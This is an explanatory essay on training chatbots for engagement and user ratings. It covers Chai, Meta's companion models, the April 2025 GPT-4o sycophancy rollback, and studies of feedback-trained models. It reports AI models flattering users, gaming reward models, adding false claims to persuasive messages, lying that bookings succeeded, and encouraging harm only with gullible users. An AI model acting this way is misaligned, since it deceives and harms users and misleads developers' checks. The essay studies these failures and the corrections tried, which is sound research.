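A question at the end of a chatbot's reply, like a cliffhanger at the end of a chapter, comes when a person is deciding whether to go on. Unlike a cliffhanger, which withholds something the author knows, the question gives the user something to do. Ignoring it can feel rude, even though nobody is waiting for an answer. Any answer counts as continued engagement, whether the user enjoyed the exchange or was just being polite.

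Many questions are useful. In role-play, for example, "What do you do next?" gives the user a turn. Counting question marks would therefore exaggerate how often chatbots ask questions just to prolong the conversation. Checking whether the user's answer affects what follows would be more informative. If a chatbot asks about someone's weekend and then ignores the reply, the question has prompted another message but done little for the user.

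Some ChatGPT replies have come closer to a real chapter break by ending in teasers. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reports that Reddit users shared examples in March 2026. One answer about a layered haircut called a wolf cut ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make without saying what it was, though it could have.

Training may not have caused those teasers. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic produced no engagement bait when tested without a system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation. This suggests that a change in ChatGPT's instructions caused the teasers, although training could have made the model easy to steer toward them. The test used a standard set of single requests, so it reveals little about companion chatbots in long conversations. OpenAI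 says it aims to be helpful, not to seek engagement for its own sake, according to Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts*.

### Chai's methods in 2025 and 2026

By January 2025 about 1.4 million people were using Chai every day. In the Latent Space interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Beauchamp said a typical session lasted 90 minutes and included about 150 messages. He called 30-day retention tests "insanely slow". Chai had replaced them with a system that shows users two replies from different models and has them choose the better one. Ranking a new model took about 5,000 replies and around three hours, and Chai was testing 20 to 50 models a day.

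Speed let Chai try far more ideas, but it also replaced one proxy with another. A reply that wins a side-by-side comparison doesn't necessarily bring a user back next month, as the 2023 results for different labels should have made clear. Beauchamp said he could make any language model 20% funnier by training it to swear, and asked whether such gains were real improvements or "superficial" ones. Outside developers could also submit models. They usually scored badly at first, then tried one theory after another until the score rose, much as web novelists adjust their openings to the daily figures.

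Beauchamp also argued that people feel they have wasted their time after scrolling through TikTok but not after talking to an AI, because they have taken part in the conversation. He based this on how users talk about the app, including some who said it had helped them with depression or eating disorders. Those users may well be right about themselves, but users who regret the time they spent on an app are less likely to write to the company. Counting them would require a survey that included people who had stopped using the app.

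His better argument was that a company can't fool users for long because they can easily switch to a competitor. The same pressure seems to have improved the work of revenue-sharing authors in Wu and Zhu's study. It works less well if users become attached to a particular character, or if every competitor is selecting for the same thing.

Chai's later claims are harder to assess because they come mostly from its own publicity. A June 2025 press release announced that Chai had trained a model that beat ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek in mobile engagement. Engagement is a poor basis for this comparison, since someone who asks ChatGPT a factual question and leaves satisfied after a minute counts against ChatGPT. Chai's *Applied Research* page lists methods such as reward models and rejection sampling, and states that engagement and income rise only when the AI gets better. Beauchamp's example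 of swearing suggests that this is false and that gaming remains a concern.

In March 2026 Chai (2026) announced a cluster of more than 5,000 processors for further training of its models, along with safeguards related to suicide and self-harm. More recently, Chai reported on its news page that it had increased its computing power for reinforcement learning tenfold, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and that improvement had not plateaued. The page doesn't specify what improved. The change of method still matters, because in 2023 Chai had only chosen among the language model's replies.

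### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta has published more about its recent work than Chai has. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024 and tested each on randomly chosen users for a week. It measured breadth, the average share of periods during the week in which a user engaged with the characters, and depth, the total engagement per person among those who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions raised both. The largest gains, in different versions, were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

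Depth, the average number of messages per person, can be misleading on its own. If 100 people send an average of 20 messages and a better version of the chatbot attracts 25 newcomers who send five each, the average falls to 17, although nobody is sending fewer than before.

Meta relied less directly on users' behaviour than Chai did. Its main reward model learned from comparisons in which trained annotators chose the more engaging reply. Nie and colleagues found the behavioural records too noisy to rely on as heavily. To help select training examples, they used two of these records: whether the user replied within ten minutes and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. They considered it an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* describes another chatbot, which was trained by reinforcement learning on engagement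 and retention signals.

Version 12, the one clear failure, shows how training too hard against a reward model can backfire. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta tested the version on the public, engagement didn't improve. Breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, although that threshold is based on only a handful of versions.

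Meta also took precautions against the chatbot equivalent of padding. Annotators may prefer longer replies, or ones with more emoji, and a reward model can learn to favour those features regardless of content. The team removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji, and tracked stock phrases such as "I feel like" throughout training. Meta could remove much of the reward for length because it wasn't selling text. Amazon standardised its pages so that authors couldn't profit from large fonts, but it still had to pay for length.

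Training for engagement was evidently compatible with training characters to follow their instructions. The share of replies that violated those instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the project. Meta worked on this separately, with annotators who challenged the characters and rewrote replies that broke the rules, so higher engagement didn't cause the improvement.

### Posts and advertisements written for an audience

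A companion chatbot is hard to check for accuracy when much of the conversation is invented. Posts about news articles are easier to check because anyone can compare them with the source. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a very small language model to write posts for the social network Bluesky. They collected existing posts that linked to articles and gave each post nine points for each repost, four for each reply and one for each like. They then subtracted the usual score for that person's posts so that popular accounts wouldn't dominate.

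The model's own posts didn't go before an audience during training. Each one earned a reward for resembling an old post that had done well:

reward = the highest value of (similarity × success)

Success runs from 0 to 1. If a new post has a similarity of 0.8 to an old post with a success of 0.9, multiplying the two gives 0.72. The new post might be closer in meaning to an unpopular post, with a similarity of 0.95 and a success of 0.3, but that product is only about 0.29. The reward is the larger product, 0.72.

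For about 80 training steps the model wrote varied posts. After 100 steps, all eight of its attempts at each article were identical, consisting of the headline followed by the link. The model kept producing these posts because the algorithm learns from differences among the eight rewards, and the rewards were now equal. It probably began producing them because Krishnan and Evans had added penalties for faults such as repetition and copying the prompt, which made a bland post the safest choice. When they penalised identical attempts, the model began repeating phrases within a post instead, much as publishers of stuffed books relabelled them "compilations" after Amazon changed its rules.

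Krishnan and Evans report better posts after further changes but leave a comprehensive evaluation to future work, so the experiment is better evidence of how this training can fail than of whether it attracts readers. One of their examples suggests that accuracy needs a separate check. The article was about DoorDash buying Deliveroo, but the improved post said DoorDash was getting an offer from Deliveroo. The original model had made the same mistake, so engagement training didn't introduce the error, but it didn't remove it either.

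El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured both the gain in appeal and the change in honesty. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news article, a model wrote two versions. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people from short descriptions and chose between the versions as each person. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

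Afterwards the trained models competed against the originals, and GPT-4o checked their messages for false claims. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
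| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Both models' posts became more popular. The share of Qwen's posts containing false claims almost tripled, from about 17 to 49 in every 1,024, while false claims in Llama's posts fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou emphasise that harmful behaviour increased in nine of their ten comparisons, which also covered populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Llama's result is the exception, and it shows that a model can gain an audience while becoming more accurate.

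The paper's summary makes the trade-off look simpler than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

The set-up helps to explain the false claims, because the simulated audience judged only the messages and didn't penalize invented details that sounded good. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article had reported at least 78 deaths. The second error is small and could easily be an ordinary mistake, but the training did nothing to discourage it.

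Simulated customers were a fair guide to real ones, at least for sales. People who compared Llama's pitches chose the trained version 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. El and Zou didn't report a similar test for the social media posts, where false claims increased the most.

### Stories steered by predicted suspense

A novel has no source article to contradict, so a story generator that pursued engagement would have to fail in other ways, perhaps by writing a plot that never resolves. *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, a November 2026 paper, describes a system that can track readers' unanswered questions, but the paper mainly tests whether a model can reproduce the rhythm of suspense and humour in human writing.

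The system uses three language models. The first, trained on about 1,500 stories, predicts how suspenseful the next passage should be on a scale from 0 to 100. The second, either GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5-27B, writes six versions of the passage. The third estimates the suspense of each version and selects the one closest to the prediction. If the prediction is 40 and the six versions score 25, 44, 58, 65, 72 and 80, the system keeps the version that scored 44, whereas Chai's method would have kept the one that scored 80.

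This difference could matter a great deal over a whole book. When the researchers asked an ordinary model to continue a stand-up routine, it tended to put a punchline in almost every passage, while human comedians alternated between setup and punchline. A system that maximised the predicted response to each passage could easily put a cliffhanger in almost every one.

The steered stories came closer to the human originals, with errors 12% to 35% smaller, and their coherence suffered little. For each story, though, the error measure counts only the closest of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 mini also stood in for the reader throughout. To check its scores, the researchers asked people which of two continuations better matched the rhythm of the original. The majority agreed with the model in 82.5% of the suspense comparisons and 72.2% of the humour comparisons. The model had scored these pairs far apart,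 and it was much less reliable for small differences. The researchers did not directly test which system's stories people preferred, and a close match to human rhythm doesn't show that people would keep reading.

None of these studies trained a novel-writing model on real readers' retention. Chai probably comes closest, since its first chatbot was trained on novels, its reward model was trained on data from real users, and the company now describes its customers as writing "interactive novels" with its bots. But those users help write the story and can ask for another version of any passage they dislike, while a novel's readers can only keep reading or stop.

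Inkitt, a publisher that chooses novels partly from data on how people read them, would be well placed to try such an experiment. Choosing manuscripts that way only selects among finished works. Rewriting a chapter because readers gave up there, then testing the new version on other readers, would be closer to training. But if the reward were the share of readers who continued to the next chapter, a model could raise it by never resolving the plot.

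## Models trained on user ratings and the corrections tried

A company that records only whether people keep chatting has to guess why. Ratings remove some of the guesswork because users say whether they approve of a particular reply. A satisfied user who leaves after one message counts against a chatbot selected for conversation length, such as Chai's, but can still give the reply a thumbs-up.

People usually rate a reply when they read it, before they know how the advice turned out. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job and open a restaurant. One reply praises the menu and the user's courage, and another points out that rent would take half the revenue. The user may well give the first reply a thumbs-up, but may need a year to find out which reply was better.

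### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can leave a heart on a reply they like. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict those hearts and used it to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up ratings was 5%. People who already like chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would improve retention.

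Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart, so the researchers made replies with hearts a tenth of their million training examples. They then trained three versions of the language model, rewarding all three for helpfulness and safety in the same proportions and two of them for predicted hearts as well. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

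| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 replies.

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts began saying goodbye at odd moments, including turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts ended replies with follow-up questions about half as often as the version trained without them. Selecting for longer conversations would tend to make such questions more common.

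The repeated goodbyes were easy to spot, but it would have been harder to notice that the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones. The reward model also tended to mark down justified refusals, and the separate safety reward only partly made up for this. The trained versions became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warm tone may be much of what users want.

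### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of truth or their interests. It praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

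In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week as the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave more detail on May 2, 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

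A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 6 and a flattering one 5, while predicted thumbs ratings score them 4 and 8. If the ratings carry a tenth of the weight, the honest reply wins 5.8 to 5.3. If they carry three-tenths, the flattering reply wins 5.9 to 5.4, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI didn't give the actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also didn't report training the same model without the thumbs signal, so the ratings' likely contribution is unproven. The first account describes thumbs ratings as an established part of OpenAI's training, so it is unclear how much the new signal added.

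Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The live comparison was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If flattery raises the ratings a company trains on, it will probably raise them in the test too. A live test can expose replies that appeal only to a reward model, as it did with version 12 of Meta's companion model, but it is much less useful for detecting replies that users like but that are bad for them.

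By Sunday, April 27, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when live tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. It also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback, and to let users choose among several personalities.

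Later figures suggest that training directly against sycophancy reduced it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early live tests of the main model, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn forms of flattery that the scorer misses.

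In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT again with help from more than 170 mental-health experts, and reported 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies to people in distress. These figures do not measure long-term satisfaction.

Complaints about flattery continued. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit between July and December 2025. One person tested ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them anyway. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out affirming replies. The researchers found the posts by searching for words associated with flattery, so the collection can't show how common the problem was or whether it had declined.

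### Simulated users who reward harm

Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns when users reward bad behaviour (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over several rounds on thumbs-style ratings from other language models that played the users.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
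|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a harmful action | A pleasant experience after the user went ahead | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

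The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of these conversations. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

In one variant, only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations rewarded the model for encouraging harm, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Background details suggested that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm with those users and give everyone else sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice would please 98 of every 100 users, while a model that tells the two groups apart can please all 100. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model normally has no information about who will judge its answer.

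Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped but didn't solve the problem. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder for the screening model to recognise as harmful.

Another correction was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. Harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations hardly decreased, but scores on standard safety tests improved, which could give a developer false confidence. Even without that mixture, scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after the harmful training. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored the same as the original.

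The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would. They repeated it with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. But the results suggest that OpenAI was fortunate that the flattery was widespread, because that was why it noticed within three days. A model that misbehaved with only 2% of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

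### Why preference training can increase agreement

Models can also learn flattery from paid annotators. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes it more common. Take a question in which the user states a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the model's answers that agree with it before training. Training changes that share by

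*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(β × score) over answers that agree with the user, *m*₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and *Z* is the average over all answers. β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Agreement increases whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. The formula describes an idealised training process that finds the best balance between scoring high and staying close to the original model.

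Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 while every correction scores 0. Agreement rises to about 40% with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 2. A model that starts at 1% agreement rises only to about 2.7% with β = 1, because *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny. Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. With four candidates from the model that agrees 20% of the time, the user would see an agreeing answer 59% of the time.

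The difference in scores depends on how strongly annotators prefer agreeing or correcting answers, as well as on which they choose more often. Suppose annotators pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement would be dangerous. The theory averages the log odds, which gives 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.1. On average, the reward model would then slightly favour correcting the user, even though annotators usually preferred agreement.

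Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the question. Users who give thumbs ratings are always rating answers to their own questions. The researchers didn't test this conjecture, but if it is right, user ratings should produce more flattery than paid annotation does.

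One test measured how often existing reward models favour agreement with the user. It added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions and compared the scores of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so optimising harder for a high score can reduce sycophancy when the reward favours the truth.

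Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer when the user is wrong:

penalty = (1 / β) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀), or zero if this is negative

In the example the penalty is exactly one point, which cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 20%. The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any the model already had. It also requires a reliable way to detect when the model agrees with a user who is wrong, which is much easier for a sum than for a restaurant plan. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. OpenAI's use of a sycophancy score to train GPT-5 seems to be a looser version of this.

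### Long answers and length penalties

The formula works for any trait that high-scoring answers share, including length, which is the closest thing in model training to padding. Annotators often have good reason to choose the longer of two answers, because it explains more, but the reward model may learn to favour length itself. Wang and colleagues explain that training then favours longer text because lengthening an answer is usually easier than improving its reasoning.

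Readers can abandon a padded novel at any chapter, which limits what the author earns from padding. An annotator judges a whole answer once, so there is no similar limit unless the padding is annoying enough to change that judgment.

One common correction estimates how much the score rises with length and subtracts that amount:

corrected score = score − *c* × length

Suppose a 300-word answer scores 4.0, a 500-word answer scores 4.6, and the penalty *c* is 0.4 points per 100 words. The corrected scores are 2.8 and 2.6, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. If the longer one contained a step that the user needed, the correction has put the worse answer first. Like Amazon's normalised pages, the formula treats useful words and filler the same.

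Efforts to remove the preference for length can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem they generated a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a correct answer (about 171) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the short version or the wordy one.

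All five reward models showed some length bias. An older one, based on a language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was long. Several newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward long answers and had apparently overcorrected. The reward models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

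Fein and colleagues propose a correction inside the reward model. They compare its activations, the internal numbers it computes before giving a score, for wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers. The average difference gives a direction associated with length, and they remove the part of each activation that lies along it. This reduced the length bias in both the older and the newer models without significantly lowering accuracy on a general test. The same method did not correct sycophancy, probably because sycophancy depends more on the context of a conversation than on any simple feature of the text.

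Developers can also check for the problem before training. Han and colleagues made sure that the scores from their heart-predicting model had little correlation with length, and average reply length then changed by no more than 2%.

### Asking people what they want to see

Social media companies face a similar choice between rewarding what people do and what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, 2023). They recruited 806 American users and showed each one, in random order, the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants described the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

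The engagement-based feed contained more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the feed of recent tweets. Users valued its tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed increased the time people spent on the site. More time on the site therefore didn't mean that people were seeing more of the political tweets they wanted.

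Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it, and kept the ten highest. Compared with the engagement-based feed, the simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility towards political opponents.

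Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from showing people fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People who say what they want to read may be asking for agreement, as users do when they reward a flattering chatbot. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by preferring those without hostility to opponents, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

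The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A feed drawn from all of Twitter might have included civil tweets from the other side that people wanted to see. The study also didn't have people use the new feed over several weeks, so it couldn't show how the feed would change users' attitudes or what people posted.

### Measuring what happens later

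Someone who asks for more tweets like the one they just read is still judging in the moment. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using measures such as regret and progress towards a goal. Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them but can be overruled. They note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold, which suggests that one personality won't suit everyone. They don't test such a mode in the paper.

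The main difficulty is deciding which replies contributed to a later outcome. Suppose the would-be restaurant owner gets 200 replies from a chatbot and reports a year later that opening the restaurant was a mistake. That one report has to be used to rate all 200 replies, though the rent or the cook may have mattered more than any of them. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as retention, which arrive late and may have little to do with a particular reply, can be much harder to predict than hearts.

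A company could avoid much of this difficulty if it kept training on immediate ratings and used later surveys only to choose which model to release. It would need enough answers to compare two or three models, but it wouldn't have to work out how much each reply contributed to those answers. For GPT-4o's April update, OpenAI could have asked the small test group a month later whether they regretted anything the model had encouraged them to do. That would have delayed the release by weeks, but OpenAI might have caught the flattery before the update reached everyone else.
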